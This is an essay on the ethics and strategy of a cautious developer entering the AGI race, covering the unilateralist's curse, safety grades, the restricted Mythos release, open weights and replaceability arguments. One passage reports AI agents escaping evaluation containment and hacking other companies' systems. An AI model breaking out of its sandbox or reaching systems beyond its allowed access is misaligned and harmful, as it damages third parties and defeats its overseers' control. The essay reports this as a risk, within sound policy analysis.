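### The unilateralist's curse

There is a general reason to be suspicious when several groups each decide for themselves whether to do something that affects everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* agents who all want what is best for the world. Any of them can take some action alone, and each takes it if its own estimate of the action's value is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one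 goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation). The chance *p* that a single agent wrongly acts is then about 16 per cent. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. This can happen even if no one is selfish or biased, because the decision falls to the agent whose error most favours acting.

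Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the American bomb project, is one of their examples. In 1939 he realised that fission could produce an enormous explosion, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped start the British project. Other physicists may well have made the same discovery and kept quiet, but they could not undo his decision by doing so.

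An agent can correct for the curse by asking how good the action would look if everybody else had judged it harmful, because its own decision only matters in that case. In one version of the model, where actions are as often good as bad, each of two agents should act only if its estimate of the action's value is at least half the size of a typical error, and each of four agents only if its estimate is at least as large as a typical error. Agents can also share their evidence, obey an existing law, or hold a vote. American microbiologists similarly stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 until a conference could agree on safety rules.

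Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who thought the action harmful and therefore never acquired the ability. This is a good reason not to treat agreement among the heads of AI companies as the judgement of the field, since researchers who thought that nobody should build AGI mostly did not found companies to build it.

The model doesn't fit the cautious team exactly, because it assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, and the whole case for entry is that it matters who builds AGI. But a similar selection effect applies to how teams judge themselves. If many groups consider entering, and each enters only if it thinks it would be much safer than the rest, a disproportionate number of the entrants will have overrated their own care. The curse also mattered more when there were few developers and a single decision could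 start a race than it does today, when one more company changes less.

Another objection is that, historically, many people who acted against their peers' judgement did good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an example. They reply that the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset a strong habit of deference. Such a habit is hard to see in AI, where investors reward people for going ahead.

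### How much is a team's confidence worth?

A team's belief that it is the careful one is weak evidence if careless teams often believe the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of developers are much more careful than the rest, and that 95 per cent of the careful ones and 80 per cent of the others consider themselves careful. Learning that a team considers itself careful then raises the probability that it is careful only from 33 to 37 per cent. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all spoke of AI's dangers, and most of them thought somebody else could not be trusted with it, but they can't all have been right about who was safest.

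However, outsiders can judge developers by their actions instead of their beliefs, and those actions differ. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
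| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

These scores reflect concrete differences in practice. Anthropic tests its models for signs of scheming and has committed to outside audits, and OpenAI works with a wide range of external testers. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no published safety framework at DeepSeek. The same three companies led the previous index, in December 2025, with grades of C+ or C, while the other five received Ds (Fortune, 2025). That stability suggests that the index measures something real, at least at the top. Lower down, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in half a year, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

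Founders' intentions have some predictive value. Of the four companies whose founders made the dangers of AI part of their purpose, three lead the table. The fourth, xAI, now scores below Meta and Alibaba, although its founder had warned about AI for a decade.

These grades don't translate directly into *c* and *r*. Ten of the 37 indicators measure how much information a company shares, so a secretive developer could be safer than its grade suggests. The institute also warns that public commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. Most importantly, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for existential safety, the category closest to the risk in the entry condition. The index gives a fairly good reason to prefer Anthropic to xAI as the builder of AGI, but a much weaker reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI.

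The case for entry depends heavily on which developer the cautious team would displace. A team half as dangerous as the likely winner could make the race somewhat worse and still reduce the overall risk, but a team nine-tenths as dangerous would have almost no such margin. A new start-up in 2026 would probably have little chance of winning and little effect, good or bad, though a well-funded public project that did not need customers might do better. OpenAI's founding in 2015 needed the strongest justification. DeepMind then had few serious competitors and its leader already took the danger seriously, so a new laboratory was unlikely to displace a much more careless developer and had a good chance of starting a race. Whether a developer already at the frontier should stop is a separate decision, because leaving would not undo the effects of having entered.

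## Does reaching a dangerous capability first help to defend against it?

A cautious developer might do some good at the frontier even if it never wins the race to AGI. Models gain dangerous abilities one by one, and other developers match each one within months. Whoever has an ability first can use that time to prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues, who made this argument in 2023, expected the companies that spend most on compute to meet dangerous capabilities first. They suggested that those companies could use their models to find software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. They also warned that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers might have such a large advantage that even a much better model could not protect people.

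### How much time a head start gives

A head start protects people completely only if defenders can put a defence in place before others get the capability. People can easily underestimate how long this takes, because a defence has to be in use, not just designed. The first holder may also shorten the time available by leaking the capability or encouraging others to develop it.

Suppose racing gives a cautious developer a capability *a* months before anyone would otherwise have had it, but also means that everyone else gets it *b* months sooner. Defenders then have the capability *a* − *b* months before everyone else. If *a* is 9 and *b* is 4, they have five months, so a defence that takes four months is ready in time. A defence that takes twelve months leaves people exposed for seven months, rather than the twelve they would have faced if attackers and defenders had got the capability on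 the same day.

Reaching the capability first doesn't have this benefit if defenders can do their work without it. A city can stockpile protective masks without a model that designs viruses, so a developer that hurries to build such a model only brings the danger four months closer. The same is true if no defence exists.

Whoever reaches a dangerous capability first can also do harm by accident, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped and hacked into other companies. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Developers run such evaluations partly to learn what they need to defend against.

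### Why software is easier to defend

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Many AI researchers have used this custom to justify publishing work that criminals could misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether the same reasoning applies to AI by asking whether a given piece of knowledge would help attackers or defenders more.

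How much publishing a discovery helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the discovery but not to make it themselves. Publication helps defenders more if an effective remedy exists, many people will work on it, and it can easily reach everyone at risk.

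Software does well on nearly all these counts. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret helps less. Locks do worse. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use, and the only complete fix was to replace the systems building by building.

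Reaching a capability first can help defenders even less in biology. Research that helps someone make a virus helps defenders only if they can develop a treatment or vaccine in reasonable time, and there is still no vaccine against HIV. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research would often resemble the harder cases, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. No software patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

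Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about publishing a discovery, whereas a cautious developer that gets a capability first may keep it private. That denies attackers easy access, but it doesn't make a remedy easier to find or distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that another group would soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

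### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity should therefore be the field where a head start works best, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders one. On 7 April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at hacking, to about 50 partners instead of releasing it to the public. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

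| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since release to partners |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, is about as good at hacking | 23 days |
| 22 May | Maintainers have fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws reported in open-source software | 45 days |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 56 days |
| August | Zhipu releases GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind | 4 to 5 months |
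| 2 November | Maintainers have fixed 629 of 5,087 flaws of all kinds reported in open-source software | 7 months |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

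Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and soon had more possible flaws than people could handle. Somebody had to confirm that each flaw was real, report it and persuade a maintainer to fix it. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but the queue was long, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

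By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) knew of fixes for only 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported. This somewhat understates the progress, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and some of the reports were recent. Anthropic had also sent more than 3,000 reports without an independent check, so some of those with no known fix may be false alarms. However, users are not protected by a published fix until they install it.

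#### How soon others caught up

The head start over other closed models lasted about three weeks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos also completed a second network that no model had solved before. But the security expert Bruce Schneier called the two models comparable in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), and added that a smaller and cheaper model did just as well if its user gave it more help.

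OpenAI must have begun training GPT-5.5 long before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Anthropic's restraint could not have prevented this. The two laboratories reached the capability at nearly the same time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic still expected that many other developers would take 6 to 12 months to have such models.

However, a closed model on general sale is less useful to attackers than one they can download, because its developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Developers permanently lose those controls when they release a model's weights, and AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. Defenders therefore had about three weeks before a similar model was on sale, and four to five months before anyone could run one unsupervised. The longer period was enough for Mozilla to make its fixes, but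 not for most of the open-source flaws to be fixed.

Access was also narrow. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, when about 200 organisations had them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an attempt in August to reach more defenders. Business customers could have the newer Mythos 5 scan their own code and send them a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they could not use the model directly. This gives defenders much of the benefit while keeping the most dangerous uses out of reach, but it came four months into the head start, which was nearly over by then.

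#### A moving target

Defenders also have to keep pace with better models. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. At AISI's February rate, the length of task a model can reliably complete grows by more than half in that time.

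The networks that Mythos Preview broke into in the spring were small and undefended. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a harder test on a company network with no deliberate way in, whose design had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

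A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra could not expect the same success against a real company, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Even so, the result suggests that by the time defenders have dealt with the flaws one model can find, the next model may find others.

### Have attacks increased?

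By early November there had been no wave of attacks using newly discovered flaws, which one might have expected if Project Glasswing had failed completely. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as noting that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, though the NCSC thought one was coming.

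Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined automated tools built to test defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But they exploited no new weaknesses, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The victims had mostly failed to take precautions that security experts had recommended for years.

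This is a problem for the argument that going first helps. Early access went to organisations that could find and fix unknown flaws, but the attackers targeted organisations that had not fixed known ones. A model that is better at finding flaws does little for a company that doesn't install updates. The evidence suggests that installing updates slowly is now at least as large a problem as finding flaws slowly. Project Glasswing may still have been useful, because attackers might have used the new flaws if nobody had repaired them.

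Attackers also have the advantage of needing only one way in. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws, and its owner has a 95 per cent chance of fixing each one in time. The chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Other protections may still stop an attacker who finds it, so this is not the chance of a successful attack. Attackers can also be more careless with automation. They lose little if an AI tool breaks something, whereas a hospital can't let one take its patient records offline. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

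### Biology

Medical defences take far longer than software repairs. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to pass American or European regulators. Governments can move faster in an emergency. They first authorised Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but manufacturing the doses and vaccinating people took many more months. Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, which is shorter than even those eleven months, though the lag in biology may be different.

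The leading developer's model could speed up some of this work. Amodei expects AI to design better drugs and, if regulators allow it, to replace some slow trials with simulations. It would help less with manufacturing or vaccine refusal. Governments could start today on several useful precautions that don't require anyone to have a dangerous model first, such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

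It is less clear how much AI helps would-be attackers in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The trial is better evidence than a written test because laboratory work takes practical skill that a model can describe but not supply. The result suggests that the need for tacit knowledge was still a barrier.

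However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI help raised the share of participants who finished the tasks from 10 to 20 per cent. If half the participants had help, a trial of this size would detect that difference only about 40 per cent of the time. Novices may also be less of a concern than people with some training, who are closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone and might gain more from AI help.

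A trial of mid-2025 models also can't settle the question for later ones. In hacking, the models of April 2026 did much better than the earlier trend implied, and a similar jump in biology would make the 2025 result out of date. Amodei thinks serious biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones, though he heads a company that sells AI. If he is right, there would be very little time to prepare, because countermeasures take years.

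### The dispute over open weights

Anthropic's policy of giving defenders early access assumes that a developer can choose who the defenders are. In July 2026 much of the technology industry argued for the opposite policy. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, opposes restricting open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend although they sell mostly closed models. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

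The signatories accepted that nobody can control a model once its weights are public. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Open weights would also let many teams examine a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. Closed models can be breached or can fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and if a few companies control all the best ones, a failure at any of them affects everybody.

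Amodei replied within days in a statement that Anthropic published. He denied ever wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might let someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, while the defence would take years even if everything went well. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and conceded that the tests would work only if China took part.

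Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The signatories are right that defenders need strong models, and the narrow access to Mythos Preview supports their point. Some defenders also can't send sensitive code to an outside company, and an open-weight model lets them keep it on their own machines. But most defenders could get what they need from a closed model, so their need for strong models supports wide access more than it supports publishing weights.

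The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker. Maintainers can fix a flaw in an open-source program for everybody who installs the update, but if an open-weight model turns out to help with an attack, attackers will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against applying conclusions from computer security to AI in this way. On biology, Amodei's argument is stronger than the signatories', because wider access to a dangerous model would not make vaccines arrive in time. Neither he nor the signatories offered data on how likely such misuse is.

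### Where going first buys safety

A head start is most valuable for software whose maker can both repair it and deliver the repair, such as a browser or a cloud service. With even a month or two of early access, the maker can fix many flaws. Volunteer projects and organisations that are slow to install updates need money and staff as well as time. In August Anthropic promised $35 million for open-source security in the form of credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use the credits to draft repairs, but not to pay someone to check them. A lead of a few months helps much less against fraud that exploits people's trust or against a new disease.

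Going first offers the least protection against an AI system that its developer can't control, because the developer would create the danger first. The developer might still learn useful safety methods from earlier, weaker models, and sharing those would help developers that are further behind. But that benefit comes from studying systems the developer can still contain, so it is not a reason to hurry to build a system that the developer can't contain.

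Even in cybersecurity, how much time defenders had depended less on how fast Anthropic moved than on how soon others released similar models. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.5 by another 90 days, defenders would have had about three and a half months before a comparable model was generally available, instead of about three weeks. Developers can therefore give defenders more time by agreeing to delay the release of dangerous capabilities, even if none of them reaches those capabilities sooner.

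## Does it matter morally that someone else would do it anyway?

People who help make something dangerous often admit that it would be better if nobody made it, but add that if they refused, someone else would. Arms dealers and weapons scientists used this replaceability argument long before AI companies did.

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the same thing, and the result will be no better. (Factual)
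2. The bad results of an act count against it only if my refusal would have prevented them. (Moral)

If both premises are true, the harm gives me no reason to refuse. But one can be true and the other false. Suppose a hired killer is right that his client has another killer on call. Hardly anyone would excuse him for that reason. The factual premise is true in his case, so anyone who condemns him is rejecting the moral one.

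AI developers usually make a stronger claim, that refusing would make the result worse because a more careless company would take their place. If that is true, it gives them a positive reason to build as well as an excuse.

It is seldom exactly true that someone else would do it anyway, and small departures from this matter when the stakes are high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 deaths on average. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the company would otherwise have hired someone just as good, refusing the job still prevents eight deaths on average. If a safety researcher who lowers the risk is just as replaceable, the good they do shrinks by the same proportion.

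### The bandits and the beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his main examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it anyway. Glover distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one's act makes only a tiny difference, and he thinks the tiny-difference claim is usually a bad excuse.

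He illustrates the tiny difference with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they want to do it again but have begun to feel guilty. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice losing one, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as before, yet the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the English wording quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

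Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, and a hundred similar acts together cause noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It doesn't apply where there is a sharp threshold. In an election, for example, an extra vote for a candidate who wins easily doesn't change the result.

The bean example doesn't refute the claim that someone else would do it anyway. If one bandit stayed at home, each villager would keep one bean. But if another bandit would take his place, the villagers would keep nothing, and the principle of divisibility wouldn't show that the first bandit made them worse off by joining the raid. In AI, the principle applies to contributions that add up, such as when one more investor slightly speeds up the race. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics course, records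 a student's doubt that such small shares of a harm can make anyone's act wrong, since each driver in Los Angeles adds so little to the smog. That doubt is weaker for a catastrophe that could kill everyone, because even a tiny share of that harm is large.

Glover takes the "someone else" excuse more seriously. He rejects the popular reply "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes "that". It would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons. But if biologists did so only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, there would be no more weapons than before. Following a version of the test that ignores what others will do can be dangerous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm alone and then be destroyed.

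Glover himself replies by looking for side effects. The scientist who refuses may find more useful research to do, and may slightly change what colleagues think of weapons work. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. A small party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. Entry into the AI race could work similarly, since each respected scientist who joins makes the race look more respectable, and more inevitable, to the next.

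Glover accepts the excuse when the side effects are too weak to outweigh it. He thinks an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work might be right to take the job. But he adds that people who accept the argument should sometimes keep quiet about it. AI developers have instead announced it publicly, to everyone who might want to use it.

### Rescuers and gunmen

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, gave examples that point in both directions. In one, four people have to stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person is ready to take any of their places, and one of the four could go elsewhere and save ten other people by himself. If he credits himself with a quarter of the miners, staying saves 25 people and leaving saves ten. But if he leaves, 110 people survive instead of 100. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral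 mathematics*, therefore rejects this "share-of-the-total" view and says we should ask what difference each act makes compared with the alternatives. By that test, the rescuer is right to leave because the fifth person can replace him.

The other example seems to refute the moral premise. Two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him die any sooner, so the moral premise implies that his death counts against neither of them. Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act itself makes no difference.

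Four years later he withdrew this in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, writing "I now believe that the mistake was mine" (Parfit 1988). He argued that the effects of single acts are enough, provided we ask what each person had reason to expect. If neither gunman knew about the other, each expected to kill and so acted wrongly. If they had agreed to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. The case is harder if each was certain that the other would shoot and had done nothing to encourage him, but Parfit thought they might still deserve blame for their motives.

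AI companies are more like the gunmen who encouraged each other. Each company's spending and product releases give the others a reason to hurry, even without an agreement to race.

The draft also describes two ways a group can be stuck with a bad result. In a "flat valley", one person acting differently changes nothing, while on a "lower peak" it makes things worse. The table applies both to a cautious developer.

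| | Flat valley | Lower peak |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds | Bad | Second-best |
| Only the cautious developer abstains | Bad | Worse than second-best |
| Everyone abstains | Best | Best |

In a flat valley, abstaining can't make the result worse, and it will make it better if enough others abstain too. Someone who cares only about results should therefore abstain if there is even a slight chance that enough others will. So a developer that says only "it would make no difference if we stopped" hasn't yet given a reason to build.

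Parfit points out that if stopping alone does even a little harm, it makes the outcome slightly worse instead of leaving it unchanged, even though everyone stopping together would be better. A company that closed would lose its revenue, and its customers would lose its products. But those losses are small compared with a global catastrophe, so a modest chance of persuading others to stop could outweigh them. To justify continuing, the developer has to argue that its absence would make things much worse, which depends on how safe the developer is and how competitors respond to it.

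### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams described someone whose refusal to take part would make things worse. His half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism*, attacks the view that people should always do whatever leads to the greatest total welfare, and J. J. C. Smart's half defends it. Williams's character George is a chemist with small children and poor health who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

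On utilitarian grounds, George should accept, because he would do the work more slowly and his family needs the money. Williams doubts this conclusion. He criticizes an idea he calls negative responsibility, that people are as responsible for a bad outcome they knowingly fail to prevent as for one they bring about.

Williams's other example shows what he thinks is missing. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty Indians. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. Williams grants that the deaths would be in some sense an outcome of Jim's refusal. But Jim wouldn't have made Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". By the same reasoning, if a cautious AI company withdrew and a careless one then built a system that caused a disaster,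 building it would have been the careless company's choice.

Williams's second point is about integrity, by which he means the connection between what people do and the commitments that make them who they are. Opposing chemical weapons is one of George's commitments. A utilitarian would count it as one more preference and expect George to set it aside whenever other people's plans turn the total against it. Williams thinks this cuts George off from his own actions. But he doesn't claim that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In Jim's case, he denies only that the utilitarian answer is obvious.

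Even if Williams is right, integrity is a limited argument against racing. It gives someone who opposes AGI a reason not to work on it. But a founder who has devoted his life to building AGI safely would keep his integrity by building it.

The best consequentialist reply is that George puts his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Glover compares this attitude to a story in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling a wicked woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off because it is *her* onion, and it breaks. Glover also thinks we confuse judging people with judging acts. We may admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot and still think he should have done it. We would admire him less if he explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and decided to preserve his integrity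 rather than save nineteen lives.

Williams expected the charge of squeamishness and replied that George's discomfort expresses a belief that the work is wrong, and that calling it squeamish assumes the belief is mistaken. Glover answers that such feelings can mislead. An atheist who went to church as a child may still feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore the feeling.

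Glover's reply works best for Jim, who can see the soldiers and their guns. George has only his colleague's word for what the other chemist would do, and the colleague wants him to take the job. AI developers are in a worse position to judge, because they predict their competitors' behaviour themselves and have much to gain from concluding that they should build. The head of a leading AI company also has more influence than George, whose example Williams thought would hardly affect anyone because his position wasn't public enough.

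### Complicity

Many people hold that taking part in a wrong counts against a person even if the wrong would have happened anyway. The same principle often applies in law. A getaway driver, for example, can't escape conviction by proving that the gang had another driver available. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, regardless of how much difference they make. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, in which no single airman made much difference to the destruction.

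The driver shares the robbers' plan and helps carry it out, so the robbery is partly his act. The reserve driver took no part, so he has robbed nobody. If being replaceable were an excuse, a gang could free all its members from blame by recruiting a reserve for each, which is absurd.

Consequentialists can explain most of this without giving up the moral premise. Punishing replaceable accomplices also deters their potential replacements, and if every possible driver fears prison, the gang may not find one. That is a good reason to have the rule. But this explanation makes the driver's guilt depend on whether punishing him is useful, and many people think instead that we may punish him because he is guilty.

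Complicity also depends on what the group is doing and why a person joined it. Someone who thinks a company's work is justified has no reason to feel complicit in it. An employee who joins a reckless project to restrain it shares less of its purpose than one who joins to speed it up, though both may help it succeed.

#### Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 for a reason much like the cautious developer's. He had convinced himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using an atomic bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) reproduces a passage from his 1985 memoir in which he says he never imagined that the Allies should use the bomb, even against Germany. He soon doubted that his presence was justified, but he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. He resigned after learning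 in late 1944 that they had given up on the bomb long before, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*.

His departure didn't stop or noticeably delay the bomb, and the United States dropped two on Japan the following August. It didn't influence his colleagues much either. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him, this was because the American authorities told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. The secrecy prevented the side effect that Glover hoped a principled refusal would have. The authorities also nearly prevented him from leaving. Security officials had compiled a thick file that accused him of spying, and his belongings vanished on the train journey home (*Rotblat*, 2009).

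Leaving did change Rotblat's own part in the project, and perhaps his later life. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize (Holdren, *Retrospective*). Resigning probably gave him more authority as a campaigner, but some scientists who had stayed also campaigned against nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much leaving helped him.

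If the moral premise is right, Rotblat had little reason to leave in 1944 except the chance to do something better elsewhere. Someone who thinks complicity matters morally can explain his decision more easily. He had helped to build a terrible weapon for one purpose, and when that purpose disappeared, he was helping to build it for purposes he didn't share. His colleagues who stayed may have had other good reasons, such as ending the war with Japan, but they could no longer say that Germany would build the bomb if they didn't.

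### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he took a job in November 2025 helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He took it even though he thinks advanced AI has a 10 per cent or greater chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it. In his view, "the only viable justifications" for trying appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds that this can also be a bad excuse, for example when people use it because they want to be part of the action.

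He defends Anthropic by comparing the world as it is with a world without the company, which he feels worse about. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, share what it learns and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He expects this to outweigh its contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also names two weak points. The comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist, and he is wary of counting on the company to do good things that would cripple its business.

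Carlsmith then considers his own effect separately from the company's. An employee normally strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But he thinks some safety researchers do enough good to be exceptions, and may be right to work even at companies more harmful than Anthropic.

Carlsmith joined partly because he thought he was especially well suited to the work, which implies that a substitute would do it less well. This is almost the reverse of the replaceability argument. An employee can't easily claim to be indispensable for safety but replaceable in everything else, because a better-behaved model is also easier to sell. Carlsmith's case therefore depends on his safety work doing more good than the harm he does by helping the business.

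One reader called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" that reaches the opposite conclusion, and said that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the company, for instance by campaigning for a treaty. Another answered that he simply weighed the same considerations differently. The critic is right that people who don't join can usually do something other than nothing, which was also true of Glover's scientist. But Carlsmith does discuss working for restraint from outside. He argues that any pause would need safety research to make good use of the time, and that a company can support restraint too.

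A different reader applied the premise that someone else would do it anyway to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and asked whether investors would replace him if he tried to take the company out of the race. The reader understood that a trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, so investors couldn't dismiss him by themselves, though a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change that arrangement.

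Money can also affect what people believe about their competitors. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic, when he could lose a huge sum if his own work showed that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith says in the post that he will try to arrange his finances so he can afford to leave, but he recognises that some risk of bias remains.

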